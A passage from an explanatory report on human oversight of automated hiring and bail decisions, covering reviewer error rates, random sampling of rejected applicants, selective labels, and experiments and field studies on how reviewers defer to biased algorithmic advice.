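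Checking also takes time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which AI reviewers checked AI-written drafts. The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so a full check, at 27 minutes, was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. Nearly every reviewer checked either everything or nothing, and they switched between the two close to that rate. People may not follow the threshold so closely, but an employer faces the same calculation.

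The formula can mislead anyone who treats *d* as fixed. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (2026) found that human review significantly reduced false matches in face recognition. Under stricter security settings, the software made fewer false matches, but reviewers caught a smaller share of them, presumably because the obvious ones were gone. Detection also varied between algorithms with similar overall accuracy. An employer that replaces its ranking tool with a better one therefore cannot assume that its reviewers will be as good at catching the new tool's mistakes.

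People also become less vigilant when errors are rare. The EDPS points to a remedy from airport security, where software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them. Planting errors in applicants' files would keep recruiters vigilant in the same way and would also give the employer an estimate of *d*.

### Why unfairness is harder to detect

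Inaccurate information often contradicts something else in the file. If the software recorded no degree but the applicant attached a certificate, a reviewer can find the mistake from that file alone. To find unfairness, the reviewer must first choose a standard of fairness, as Langer and colleagues point out. One reviewer may think equal exam results deserve equal scores, while another may want to allow for the schools the applicants attended.

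*On Bias in Detecting Bias* (Jakob, Shechter and colleagues, 2026) describes two more obstacles. First, there may be nobody to compare the person with. Someone who sees a civil servant being unfriendly to an immigrant may not know how that civil servant treats everyone else. Second, people in different groups tend to differ in other ways too. A landlord may have turned down a Muslim applicant because of religion, or because another applicant documented sounder finances. A ranked list contains thousands of possible comparisons, but a reviewer would have to find two applicants who match in every relevant way except, say, sex. Even then, a single gap in scores might have some other cause.

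The same researchers removed much of this ambiguity in experiments on pay rises. Participants learned a rule for who deserved a rise, then saw each employee's name, portrait and scores along with the company's decision, and flagged decisions that might be biased. When a decision was harmful, their threshold for suspecting discrimination was much lower, but their sensitivity changed only slightly. They were also influenced by whether the case fitted the usual picture of gender discrimination.

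Those habits could cause trouble in reviewing a ranking. An undeserved high score pushes someone else below the cut-off, but the reviewer doesn't see that harm because the other person is in a different file. Reviewers may therefore examine a rejected woman's case closely and readily approve a man whom the software had favoured.

Since such patterns show up in totals, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) assigns fairness between groups to longer-term oversight of many decisions.

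### The applicants below the cut-off

Everything so far assumes that the reviewer sees the case. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants in the ICO's illustration are suitable, and that the company reads only the top 500 applications, 300 of which come from suitable people. The ranking is useful, since 60% of the top 500 are suitable compared with 10% of all applicants. A perfect reviewer would keep those 300 people and turn down the other 200, but would recover none of the 700 suitable people ranked lower. Even with full authority to override any score, the reviewer would lack what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access to these 700 cases.

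Even a perfect ranking would leave out 500 suitable applicants, because there are 1,000 of them and the reading list has room for 500. The software's errors therefore account for only 200 of the 700 left out, which is the number of places that went to unsuitable people.

Reading every application at one minute each would take about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks for one person. Reading the top 500 would take a little over eight hours. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) cites a study in which recruiters for software engineering jobs spent even less time, a median of 31 seconds on each CV. Reading everyone also gives an imperfect reviewer more chances to make mistakes. A recruiter who mistakenly passes 3% of unsuitable people would add about 270 of them to the shortlist.

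### What a random sample adds

A company can estimate how many suitable people are among the 9,500 below the cut-off by reading a random sample of their files. Reading 200 takes three hours and 20 minutes and should turn up about 15 suitable people, whom the company can invite. Fifteen out of 200 is 7.5%, which suggests about 710 suitable people in the whole group. The usual textbook approximation for sampling error gives a 95% range of roughly 350 to 1,050.

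That approximation can be unreliable when estimating a small share from a small sample. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) uses exact methods instead, and an exact calculation here gives about 400 to 1,150. Both ranges are wide, but they rule out the possibility that the ranking missed hardly anyone.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also prove that no amount of checking inside the selected group can put a useful limit on the number of suitable people missed outside it. If one recruitment drive has 700 suitable people below the cut-off and another has none, but their top 500 files are identical, a reviewer who reads only those 500 files will see the same thing in both.

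Firm assurance also takes a lot of reading. If the sample contains no suitable people, the number of files the company needs to read is roughly proportional to the size of the unread pool divided by the number of missed people it wants to rule out. To be 95% confident that it had missed fewer than 100 suitable people in an unread pool of 9,500, the company would need to read about 280 files and find nobody suitable. To be equally confident that it had missed fewer than 10, it would need to read about 2,460 with the same result.

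Lawyers already use such samples when software helps them search large collections of documents for a court case. They call the share of relevant documents in the unread pile "elusion". According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), a sample of 2,399 documents is enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points, and people in the field became somewhat fixated on that number.

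An employer that reports elusion alone could make its process look better than it is. In this example, the company could truthfully say that only 7% of the applicants it rejected were suitable, even though it missed 70% of all the suitable people who applied. An employer should report both figures, and it should fix the cut-off before it looks at the sample. If it moves the cut-off because of what it finds, it needs a new sample to test the new cut-off.

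The estimate also depends on the reader's judgement. About 185 of the 200 sampled people are unsuitable, so a reader who mistakenly passes 3% of them will add five or six false finds to the count. A second reader could check the apparent finds with little effort, but checking only those would miss any suitable people the first reader turned down.

The EDPS also objects that sampled review usually happens after the decision has taken effect and does not help people outside the sample. An employer can avoid the first problem by reading the sample before sending any rejections. But about 685 suitable people are still below the cut-off, and helping them would require a better ranking or more reading.

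### Why outcomes are missing for rejected people

A reader's opinion of a CV is a guess about how well someone would do the job. Performance at work would be better evidence, but the company has it only for the people it hired. Researchers call it the selective labels problem when an earlier decision determines whose outcomes anyone can observe. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the term's formal use in machine learning to Lakkaraju and colleagues in 2017, and a closely related medical idea to Begg and Greenes in 1983. Begg and Greenes were writing about diagnostic tests whose accuracy doctors could check only in patients selected for a definitive examination.

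D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, observes that the data for judging a new system come from the decision process it is supposed to improve. If 95 of the company's 100 recruits turn out well, their success gives no information about the 700 suitable people the company never read about.

Missing outcomes can distort training as well as testing. Recruitment systems learn from clicks and hires, but Zhao and Wei note that these signals mix whether a recruiter saw a candidate, liked them and thought them qualified. A model that treats everyone without a job offer as unsuitable may learn to repeat the earlier ranking's mistakes.

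Fairness tests have the same limitation. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that comparing outcomes among accepted people ignores any disparity among those rejected. The women the company hired might perform as well as the men, even if the software had turned away hundreds of good women. Another model can be used to predict the missing outcomes, but the fairness result is then only as reliable as those predictions.

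The problem is harder in courts, where a judge may release a defendant with a high risk score because of something reassuring that came up at the hearing and isn't in the data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains that such private information makes it harder to say how an algorithm's choices would compare with the judge's. The New Mexico attendance figures, for instance, cover only released defendants, and detained defendants might have behaved differently if released.

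The direct solution is to give some low-ranked people a chance and record what happens. Li and colleagues explored a version of this with applications for consulting, finance and data science jobs at a large American firm. They compared the firm's recruiters with two algorithms. One selected the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. The other added a bonus for uncertainty, so between two applicants with the same predicted chance, it favored the one whose prediction was less certain.

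| Who chose the interviewees | Share of interviewees who were Black or Hispanic | Estimated share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Algorithm using predictions only | 4.2% | 32% |
| Algorithm with a bonus for uncertainty | 24.3% | 27% |

With the bonus, the hiring rate was five points lower than with predictions alone, but the firm would have interviewed far more people from groups it had rarely considered. Li and colleagues faced the problem of selective labels themselves. They could not see how applicants the firm never interviewed would have fared, so they inferred it from similar applicants who were interviewed. As a check, they used the firm's random assignment of applicants to screeners, some of whom were stricter than others. The strict screeners' choices were no better than the lenient ones', which suggests that recruiters weren't picking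 up on merits missing from the data. Being hired is still not the same as doing the job well, and they had performance ratings for only a small group.

### Choosing which files people read

These arguments support different ways to use the same reviewing time. The table applies each way to the 10,000 applicants, assuming a reviewer who makes no mistakes and takes one minute per file.

| Files read | Time | Suitable people recovered from below position 500 |
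|---|---|---|
| Top 500 | 8 hours 20 minutes | None |
| Positions 251 to 750 | 8 hours 20 minutes | Those in positions 501 to 750 |
| Top 500 and a random 200 from the rest | 11 hours 40 minutes | About 15, plus an estimate of how many remain |
| All 10,000 | 167 hours | All 700 |

The second row sends uncertain cases to people. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) describes a system with two thresholds that accepts everyone above the upper one, rejects everyone below the lower one and sends the rest to reviewers. The organisation sets the thresholds so that the middle band fits its reviewing budget, and adjusts them if one kind of error is worse than the other. This uses reviewers' time efficiently if the cases marked uncertain are the ones the software is likely to get wrong, because reviewing an obvious case seldom changes the decision.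 But it cannot help an applicant whom the software ranked 3,000th with high confidence, and the EDPS warns that systems often fail to flag cases they cannot handle reliably. In this example, 9,250 people would also be rejected without human involvement, so the legal restrictions on solely automated decisions would apply again.

Reviewers can also judge each file before they see its score. Sterz and colleagues explain that a high or low score anchors reviewers, drawing their attention to whatever in the file agrees with it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) finds that combining independent human and AI judgements gives more accurate results than showing people the AI's advice and letting them decide. But *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* reports an experiment in which requiring physicians to make an independent assessment first did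 not improve their oversight.

A file's place in a ranked list reveals its score, so the employer would have to shuffle the files as well as hide the scores. It could mix the random 200 from below the cut-off with the top 500, so that recruiters would not know which applicants the software had rejected. They would then have no score to defer to, and the employer could compare their verdicts on the two groups.

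## Controlled experiments with human reviewers

Experiments can show whether reviewers defer to a score, which is rarely clear from an employer's records. Researchers randomly assign the advice each person sees, so if people who see biased advice choose differently from people who see none, the advice caused the difference.

### Choosing three of five CVs

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, gave American adults a job description and the CVs of five men, and asked them to choose three for interview within four minutes. Two of the men were White, and two others were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. Their names and club memberships signalled their race, and other volunteers had rated the four men's work histories as similarly good. The researchers included the fifth man, who lacked the right experience, to check that participants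 were paying attention.

Each participant made four such choices, for jobs drawn from a list of 16. Half of the listed jobs were well paid, such as nurse practitioner, and half were poorly paid, such as usher. Participants made the first choice without AI advice. For the other three, they saw AI recommendations with no racial bias, moderate bias and severe bias, in random order. The researchers simulated the AI, which let them set its bias exactly. For the moderate level, they ran CVs through three real language models and copied the rate at which those models preferred White candidates, or reversed the preference. At the severe level, the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

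Anyone who avoided the unqualified man had to pick two candidates from one group and one from the other. The table compares how often the AI favoured the White pair with how often participants did, estimated from 1,526 choices by 528 people.

| AI advice | Well-paid jobs: AI favoured White pair | Well-paid jobs: participants did | Poorly paid jobs: AI favoured White pair | Poorly paid jobs: participants did |
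|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| No bias | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

With unbiased AI advice or none, people chose the groups at similar rates. When the advice was moderately biased, their choices did not differ significantly from the AI's. When it was severely biased, they resisted a little but still followed it at least 85% to 90% of the time.

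These participants could compare equally qualified candidates of different races side by side, an advantage reviewers of a real list seldom have, yet their choices still reproduced the AI's bias. But following the advice did not lower the quality of their choices, and a recommendation is a convenient way to break a tie. The AI never recommended the unqualified man, so the experiment could not test whether people would accept a bad candidate because the AI recommended one. Its results are most relevant near a cut-off, where many applicants are about equally good and a small influence decides who gets the interview.

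The researchers also asked participants what they thought of the AI's advice. For well-paid jobs, people who rated it as poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates when the AI was severely biased against them than when there was no AI. People who called the advice unimportant changed their choices by only 4% on average when severe bias matched racial stereotypes, but by 49.3% when it contradicted those stereotypes. They may have noticed only the familiar kind of bias. This analysis was exploratory, but it is a reason to doubt a manager who says that the scores don't affect their decisions.

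The final figures exclude 345 of the original 2,300 choices because someone had picked the unqualified man, and another 429 because of a mistake in how often the AI favoured each group. Because of the first exclusion, the results describe fairly attentive people.

### Professionals who had a warning

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes a larger experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. First, 528 members of the public, who served as the applicants, added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They also played a game in which they received a loan, saw it triple and decided how much to return. The professionals then chose which applicants to "hire"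 for the sums or "lend" to in the game, and their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had done.

For each task, the researchers trained two AI models on the applicants' results. The generic model used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The fair model used neither. Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, with the generic model's grades, the fair model's grades or no AI. The researchers told those who saw the generic model's grades that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

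The warning did not prevent discrimination. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women. With the fair model, that tendency disappeared, and with the generic model, they favoured men. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one.

The reviewers didn't follow either model closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They were thinking for themselves, but their overrides did not remove the discriminatory part of the advice. A high override rate therefore gives an auditor poor evidence that reviewers are correcting bias.

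Beforehand, 51% of the reviewers said they preferred male applicants and 60% said they preferred Germans, and both Germans and Italians tended to prefer their compatriots. These preferences influenced choices about as much with either model as with no AI, so the fair model removed one source of discrimination but left the reviewers' own. The researchers had worried that people might use fair advice as a baseline and discriminate more precisely, but they found no sign of this.

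Money probably contributed, since most participants would have earned more by always following either model, including the discriminatory one. An employer creates a similar incentive if it judges recruiters only on how well their hires perform. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the professionals, who put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the model.

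Professional training did not protect people from biased AI advice in a 2022 experiment on mental health emergencies either. *Just Following AI Orders* found that clinicians and lay people showed no racial bias when they decided alone whether to send medical help or the police, but both groups called the police more often for African-American people when a biased AI told them what to do. Nobody had told them that the AI could be biased, according to MIT EECS's *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions*. By contrast, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that human review at the recruitment company Jobindex made AI recommendations more balanced between men and women.

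The kind of software may matter too. Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, showed online workers eight short biographies and asked them to pick the four people who had a given job. Some workers had advice from a neural network and others from a simpler model that used word counts. The screens looked identical. These were the results for surgeons:

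| Who chose | Share of surgeons found | Lead of male over female surgeons |
|---|---|---|
| Workers alone | 61% | 6 points (not significant) |
| Workers with the neural network | 68% | 3 points (not significant) |
| Workers with the word-count model | 74% | 16 points |

The workers accepted 81% of the word-count model's mistakes about surgeons, compared with 65% of the neural network's. Peng and colleagues suggest that people found the simpler model easier to understand and so trusted it more. They collected the data in 2019, and both models are now old, but the result is another reason to retest reviewers when an employer changes its tool.

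### When the advice is badly wrong

Reviewers who miss subtle biases may also miss the worst mistakes, as they did in an experiment described in *Putting a Human in the Loop*, a post by Sele and Chugunova on Oxford Law Blogs. In 2021, 292 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, used short personal profiles to predict how other people had done in a maths test. They could get an estimate from a statistical model or from other people. The researchers had matched the two sources so that their estimates were almost identical, and both were wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles on average.

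The students were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small errors, and when they did adjust the worse estimates, they tended to change them by less. This happened whether the estimates came from the model or from people. Overall, the adjustments made predictions less accurate.

One explanation is that the students had little information. If someone did far better in maths than their profile suggested, the estimate would be badly wrong, but nothing in the profile would show it. A recruiter who sees only a score and a two-line summary has the same problem. Telling reviewers to look out for serious errors cannot help if they lack the evidence to recognise them.

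Being able to adjust the estimate also made students more likely to prefer the algorithm to an equally accurate human. The share who did rose by seven percentage points, from 66%, and students felt more confident in their predictions. Sele and Chugunova see a trade-off, because oversight encouraged people to use the system but may have made the results worse. This resembles the "false sense of security" that Green describes, except that here the reviewers themselves have it.

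Reviewers can follow a wrong AI suggestion even when the evidence is on the screen and they are trained to read it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Even very experienced radiologists rated only 45.5% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was right. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% with correct suggestions to 19.8% with wrong ones.

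Before Green proposed that agencies test their oversight, Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019) was among the early experiments on how people use algorithmic predictions. Peng and colleagues write that this early research found algorithms can help people decide more accurately, but an accurate model does not always produce accurate decisions. In their own test, the neural network found 89% of the surgeons by itself, while workers using its predictions found 68%.

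*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, and the losses came mainly in decision-making. When people alone were better than the AI, however, the combination outperformed both. Those AI systems are now several generations old, and as software improves, fewer reviewers will outperform it on their own. An organisation may still want a person to hear objections and answer for the result, but it should not assume that the person will make the decisions more accurate.

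### Advice that reviewers can check

The clearest success comes from a task where reviewers could verify the advice quickly. In American debt cases, a court can issue a default judgment for the creditor if the defendant does not respond. Only 6% of defendants in debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County respond, so court staff are often the only people checking the creditor's papers. They have about four minutes per case to verify more than a dozen requirements.

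Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, checked 188 cases in which the court had already ruled for the creditor. They found that 4% had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment, and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount. They then built an assistant with GPT-4.1, a 2025 language model. For each requirement, it gave a yes-or-no recommendation and an explanation with quotations from the case file. Users could open the file at the relevant page.

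To test it, they trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. They randomly chose which students had the assistant. Those students were 25.9% faster and, averaged across the seven requirements, 5.3 percentage points more accurate. The table shows four of the requirements.

| Requirement | Students alone | Students with assistant | Assistant alone |
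|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the claim is in time | 78% | 88% | 87% |
| Amount of the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 89% |
| Judgment requested matches the complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% |

The gains were largest where students had to search long files for specific facts. Students with the assistant often did slightly better than the assistant alone, although those differences were not statistically significant. They caught most of its mistakes, but on several requirements they accepted some wrong recommendations in cases that students without the assistant had judged correctly.

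Accuracy also rose partly because students made fewer objections to valid claims, so the headline figure overstates the benefit to debtors. For the address requirement, students with the assistant found 12 of the 19 defects, one fewer than students without it, but made far fewer mistaken objections. Debtors benefited more where the amount requested did not match the complaint, since students found 17 of 18 defects with the assistant and 11 without it. These numbers are too small to show how many unjust judgments the tool would prevent. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study with the court.

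A hiring tool could copy part of this design by reporting, for example, that an applicant has no forklift licence, which a recruiter can check against the CV in seconds. The recruiter couldn't use the CV to confirm or refute a score of 58 out of 100 for "fit".

New information can also help recruiters. In the *Better Together* (2025) experiments, recruiters who received a report on an AI-run interview shortlisted people who were more likely to pass a final interview, conducted by someone who had not seen the earlier results. Among finalists whose CV scores were below the maximum for their role, 62% of those chosen with the report were at least mid-level in all three technical skills, compared with 32% of those chosen from CVs alone. The experiments did not test how often recruiters would notice a mistake in the report.

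### Attempts to improve review

According to *Show me the evidence* (2026), most remedies either encourage reviewers to examine the evidence themselves or help them understand how reliable the system is. A simple way to encourage independent thought is to make reviewers decide before they see the system's advice.

In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) ran an experiment with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. Eighty judged each classroom scenario before seeing the AI's recommendation, 80 saw the recommendation first and 80 had no AI. In one scenario, a pupil rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading recommendation treated the pupil's silence as a lack of engagement.

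When the advice was misleading, the odds of a fully correct answer were 1.91 times as high for trainees who judged first. When the advice was correct, their odds were 0.82 times as high (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 1.13). That difference was not statistically significant, and judging first might not lower the odds at all or might lower them substantially.

The loss of accuracy when the advice is correct matters because half of the recommendations in the experiment were wrong, far more than an employer would tolerate. Suppose reviewers who see the advice first are right 50% of the time when it is misleading and 80% when it is correct. Applying Yan's odds ratios, judging before seeing the advice would change those figures to about 66% and 77%. If both estimates held, judging first would increase overall accuracy only when the advice was wrong in more than about 18% of cases. At an error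 rate of 5%, it would lower accuracy by about 2.4 points. If judging first does not actually reduce accuracy when the advice is correct, it would help at any error rate. The method also failed to improve physicians' oversight in the experiment on medical diagnosis, which is another reason to test it locally first.

Judging first is an example of cognitive forcing, which means interrupting people to make them think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, report an experiment with 199 people in which three forcing designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. But the designs also reduced reliance on correct advice, as *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out, and participants' results did not differ significantly from those of people working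 without AI.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), participants often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. A recruiter with 500 files to read might well enter a hasty first judgement to get to the next screen.

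*AI Watchdog* reports that, across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. That fits the result in the debt cases, where a quotation saved students from searching a file that averaged about 55 pages. A list of factors behind a "fit" score gives the reviewer more to read but doesn't make the score easier to check.

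Reviewers can also recognise a problem without correcting it. *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) describes an experiment by Biermann, Horton and Walter in which a simple explanation helped more people recognise that an algorithm was biased but did not improve their decisions on average. Feedback on past decisions improved both recognition of the bias and decisions. Walter expects feedback to work best when the algorithm, the task and the reviewer stay the same.

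Hiring rarely offers such conditions, and employers don't see how rejected applicants would have performed, but planted errors would give recruiters at least some feedback. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the full report for the Commission, also recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and biases, although its experiment did not test this.

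Another idea is to present the case for both answers. Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people to answer difficult general questions with a 2023 version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. Reading the AI's arguments for each answer improved accuracy when the AI was wrong, but not overall. In a second study, participants could research the AI's answers online, and afterwards they had more confidence in those answers, including the wrong ones. Extra time therefore does not guarantee better review if people spend it looking for confirmation.

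Wilson and colleagues tested whether prompting people to reflect on bias changed which candidates they chose. Half of the participants took an implicit association test before choosing, and the others took it afterwards. The test measured how strongly they associated racial groups with high or low status by timing how quickly they sorted words and pictures. Some employers already use such tests in training. Among people who took it first, preference for Black candidates in well-paid jobs was 13% higher, and the increase for Hispanic candidates was similar. For Asian candidates, the change was in poorly paid jobs, where preference for them was 12.6% lower.

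*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues) mentions the 13% in its abstract, but the evidence for it is weak. The order of the tasks had a statistically significant effect that depended on whether the job was well paid, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. People's scores on the test did not predict their choices. If the test helped, it may have done so by making people think about race just before they chose, and nobody measured whether the effect lasted until the next day.

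### From five CVs to thousands

The low stakes in these experiments are probably a more serious limitation than the use of lay participants. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' study received $8.65 whomever they chose, and they would never have to work with that person or defend the decision. Real recruiters might take more care. The use of lay participants is less of a concern because hiring experience made no clear difference in that study, and the Joint Research Centre tested professionals.

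Other features of the experiments may make reviewers look better than they are in practice. Dratsch's radiologists saw wrong suggestions in 30% of the later cases, and Yan's trainees in half. Reviewers might be less vigilant with a tool that is usually right, and catch a smaller share of its mistakes. Most participants also finished within a few hours, before boredom or months of mostly good advice could reduce their attention.

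The experiments differ most from real rankings in that participants had every candidate in front of them. They compared two applicants, five CVs or eight biographies, and never had to decide which of 10,000 files to open. The ICO's hiring manager, who only glanced at the candidates marked red, failed at that earlier stage. Because the experiments leave it out, an employer cannot use them to estimate how many missed candidates its reviewers would recover from below the cut-off.

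An employer could fill some of these gaps by running an experiment. Zhao and Wei recommend comparing at least three groups: people working alone, people who see the AI's prediction, and people who also see reasons linked to evidence in the file. They would measure decision time, how often reviewers correct mistakes, how serious the remaining errors are, and whether reviewers defer to the system more for some groups than for others. If the employer used its own recruiters and tool, and placed some wrongly scored applicants far down a long list, it would have the kind of evidence Green wants before a system goes into use.

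## Field studies of reviewers at work

In field studies, recruiters fill real vacancies and judges rule on real defendants. These reviewers often choose when to consult the software, which can make it hard to tell how the software affected their decisions.

### Recruiters who can skip the list

Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact suitable people about vacancies. Since 2023, software has shown them 100 ranked candidates at the start of each search. They can work through this list and then look for more people, or skip it and search from scratch. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs over 27 months for *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* Recruiters used the list for 37,070 jobs and skipped it for the other 21,695.

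Kaya and Bogers compared women with men using the conditional demographic parity ratio. It divides the share of available women who were selected by the share of available men who were selected. A ratio of 1 means that women and men were selected at the same rate. At 0.8, a recruiter who contacts 10 out of every 1,000 men in the database contacts 8 out of every 1,000 women. The ratio is called "conditional" because the comparison can be limited to certain candidates, such as those qualified for the job.

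| Who chose the candidates | Average ratio of women's chances to men's |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who used the list: people they took from it | 0.791 |
| Recruiters who used the list: people they then found by searching | 0.876 |
| Recruiters who used the list: everyone they contacted | 0.854 |

The first row imagines that Jobindex had automatically contacted the AI's top candidates, as many for each job as the recruiters really contacted. Every method favoured men, but the combination of AI and recruiters did so least. Its lead over recruiters alone is 0.041. (The paper's text gives 0.063, which is actually the gap between the fourth row and the second.)

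Recruiters corrected some of the imbalance by choosing among the AI's candidates. Those choices alone would have left their results slightly less balanced than those of colleagues who ignored the AI, but they did better because they could also contact people who were not on the list. When recruiters used the list, the balance also improved at each step, with the ratio rising from 0.734 for candidates whose entries they saw to 0.783 for those whose CVs they opened and 0.854 for those they contacted.

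Recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on how difficult the job seemed and which industry it was in, and this weakens the comparison between them. The AI's top candidates had a ratio of 0.710 in the jobs where recruiters used the list and 0.699 across all jobs, which implies roughly 0.68 in the jobs where they didn't use it. This difference of about 0.03 existed before recruiters selected anyone, so the kinds of jobs may explain much of the 0.041 difference.

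The ratios also compare the people selected with everyone whose CV was online, so they don't adjust for qualifications. If fewer women than men in the database were electricians, a fair search for electricians would produce a ratio below 1. Such differences can't be the whole explanation, because men had better chances even in some fields where most candidates were women. In childcare, 63.7% of the CVs were from women, but a woman's chance of hearing from a recruiter was 0.73 times a man's.

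Recruiters at Jobindex made the AI's choices more balanced, but they worked from search results that hide candidates' names, photos, birth dates and gender. Recruiters who can see names may not have the same effect. More balanced lists did not draw fewer positive replies from candidates, but Jobindex doesn't learn whom its clients hire, and a woman who replies positively may still not get the job.

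### Judges who see a risk score

Courts have better records of outcomes, since they know whether a released defendant returned to court and whether the police made a new arrest. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on risk scores in criminal courts. They conclude that the scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, that judges often override them, and that there is no sign that judges rely on them too much. In Virginia, the influence of a sentencing score shrank over time. They warn that good studies are few and almost all American.

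A judge has plenty of room to improve on these scores. One standard measure of accuracy is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a person who later offends or misses court than to one who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect tool would give 1. The review cites a study of six American bail tools that found values between 0.64 and 0.73.

The best test of whether scores help judges is a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. It used the Public Safety Assessment, the same bail score that New Mexico uses. A formula turned the score into a recommendation for either cash bail or release on a signature alone. The researchers computed a recommendation in every case but gave it to the judge in only about half, chosen at random. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares the judge's decisions in the two groups.

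| Judge's decision compared with the recommendation | Judge did not see it (943 cases) | Judge saw it (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| More lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Stricter | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge would have reached the software's result in about 70% of cases without seeing its recommendation (middle column). Seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, to about three-quarters of cases (last column). An auditor who had only the last column might think that the judge deferred to the software in all of those cases.

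To find out whether that change improved the decisions, the researchers had to address the selective labels problem. A judge can err by releasing someone who then offends or by demanding bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble. Researchers can't count the second kind of error directly, but random assignment lets them calculate the difference in errors between the two groups.

Suppose that each group has 1,000 defendants, and that *N* people in each group would stay out of trouble if released. Without the score, the judge releases 700 people, of whom 600 stay out of trouble and 100 do not. The judge has therefore mistakenly released 100 people and mistakenly detained *N* − 600. With the score, the judge releases 720 people, of whom 625 stay out of trouble and 95 do not, so the judge has mistakenly released 95 and mistakenly detained *N* − 625. The total number of errors is 30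 lower with the score, whatever *N* is.

In the interim data from the real trial, the score made no significant difference to the judge's error rate. The judge's overrides were useful on the whole, because following the recommendation every time would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, mainly by requiring cash bail from more people who posed no problem.

A small overall effect can hide changes in who benefits. An earlier analysis of the trial by Imai and colleagues, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect, but it found hints that the score made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men with high scores. It found no substantial effect on racial differences.

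Overrides had much worse results among bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic region of the United States. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied these judges, who numbered 62 according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one simply by releasing fewer people, so they compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. Because cases reach strict and lenient judges more or less at random, they could estimate the missing outcomes for defendants who were not released.

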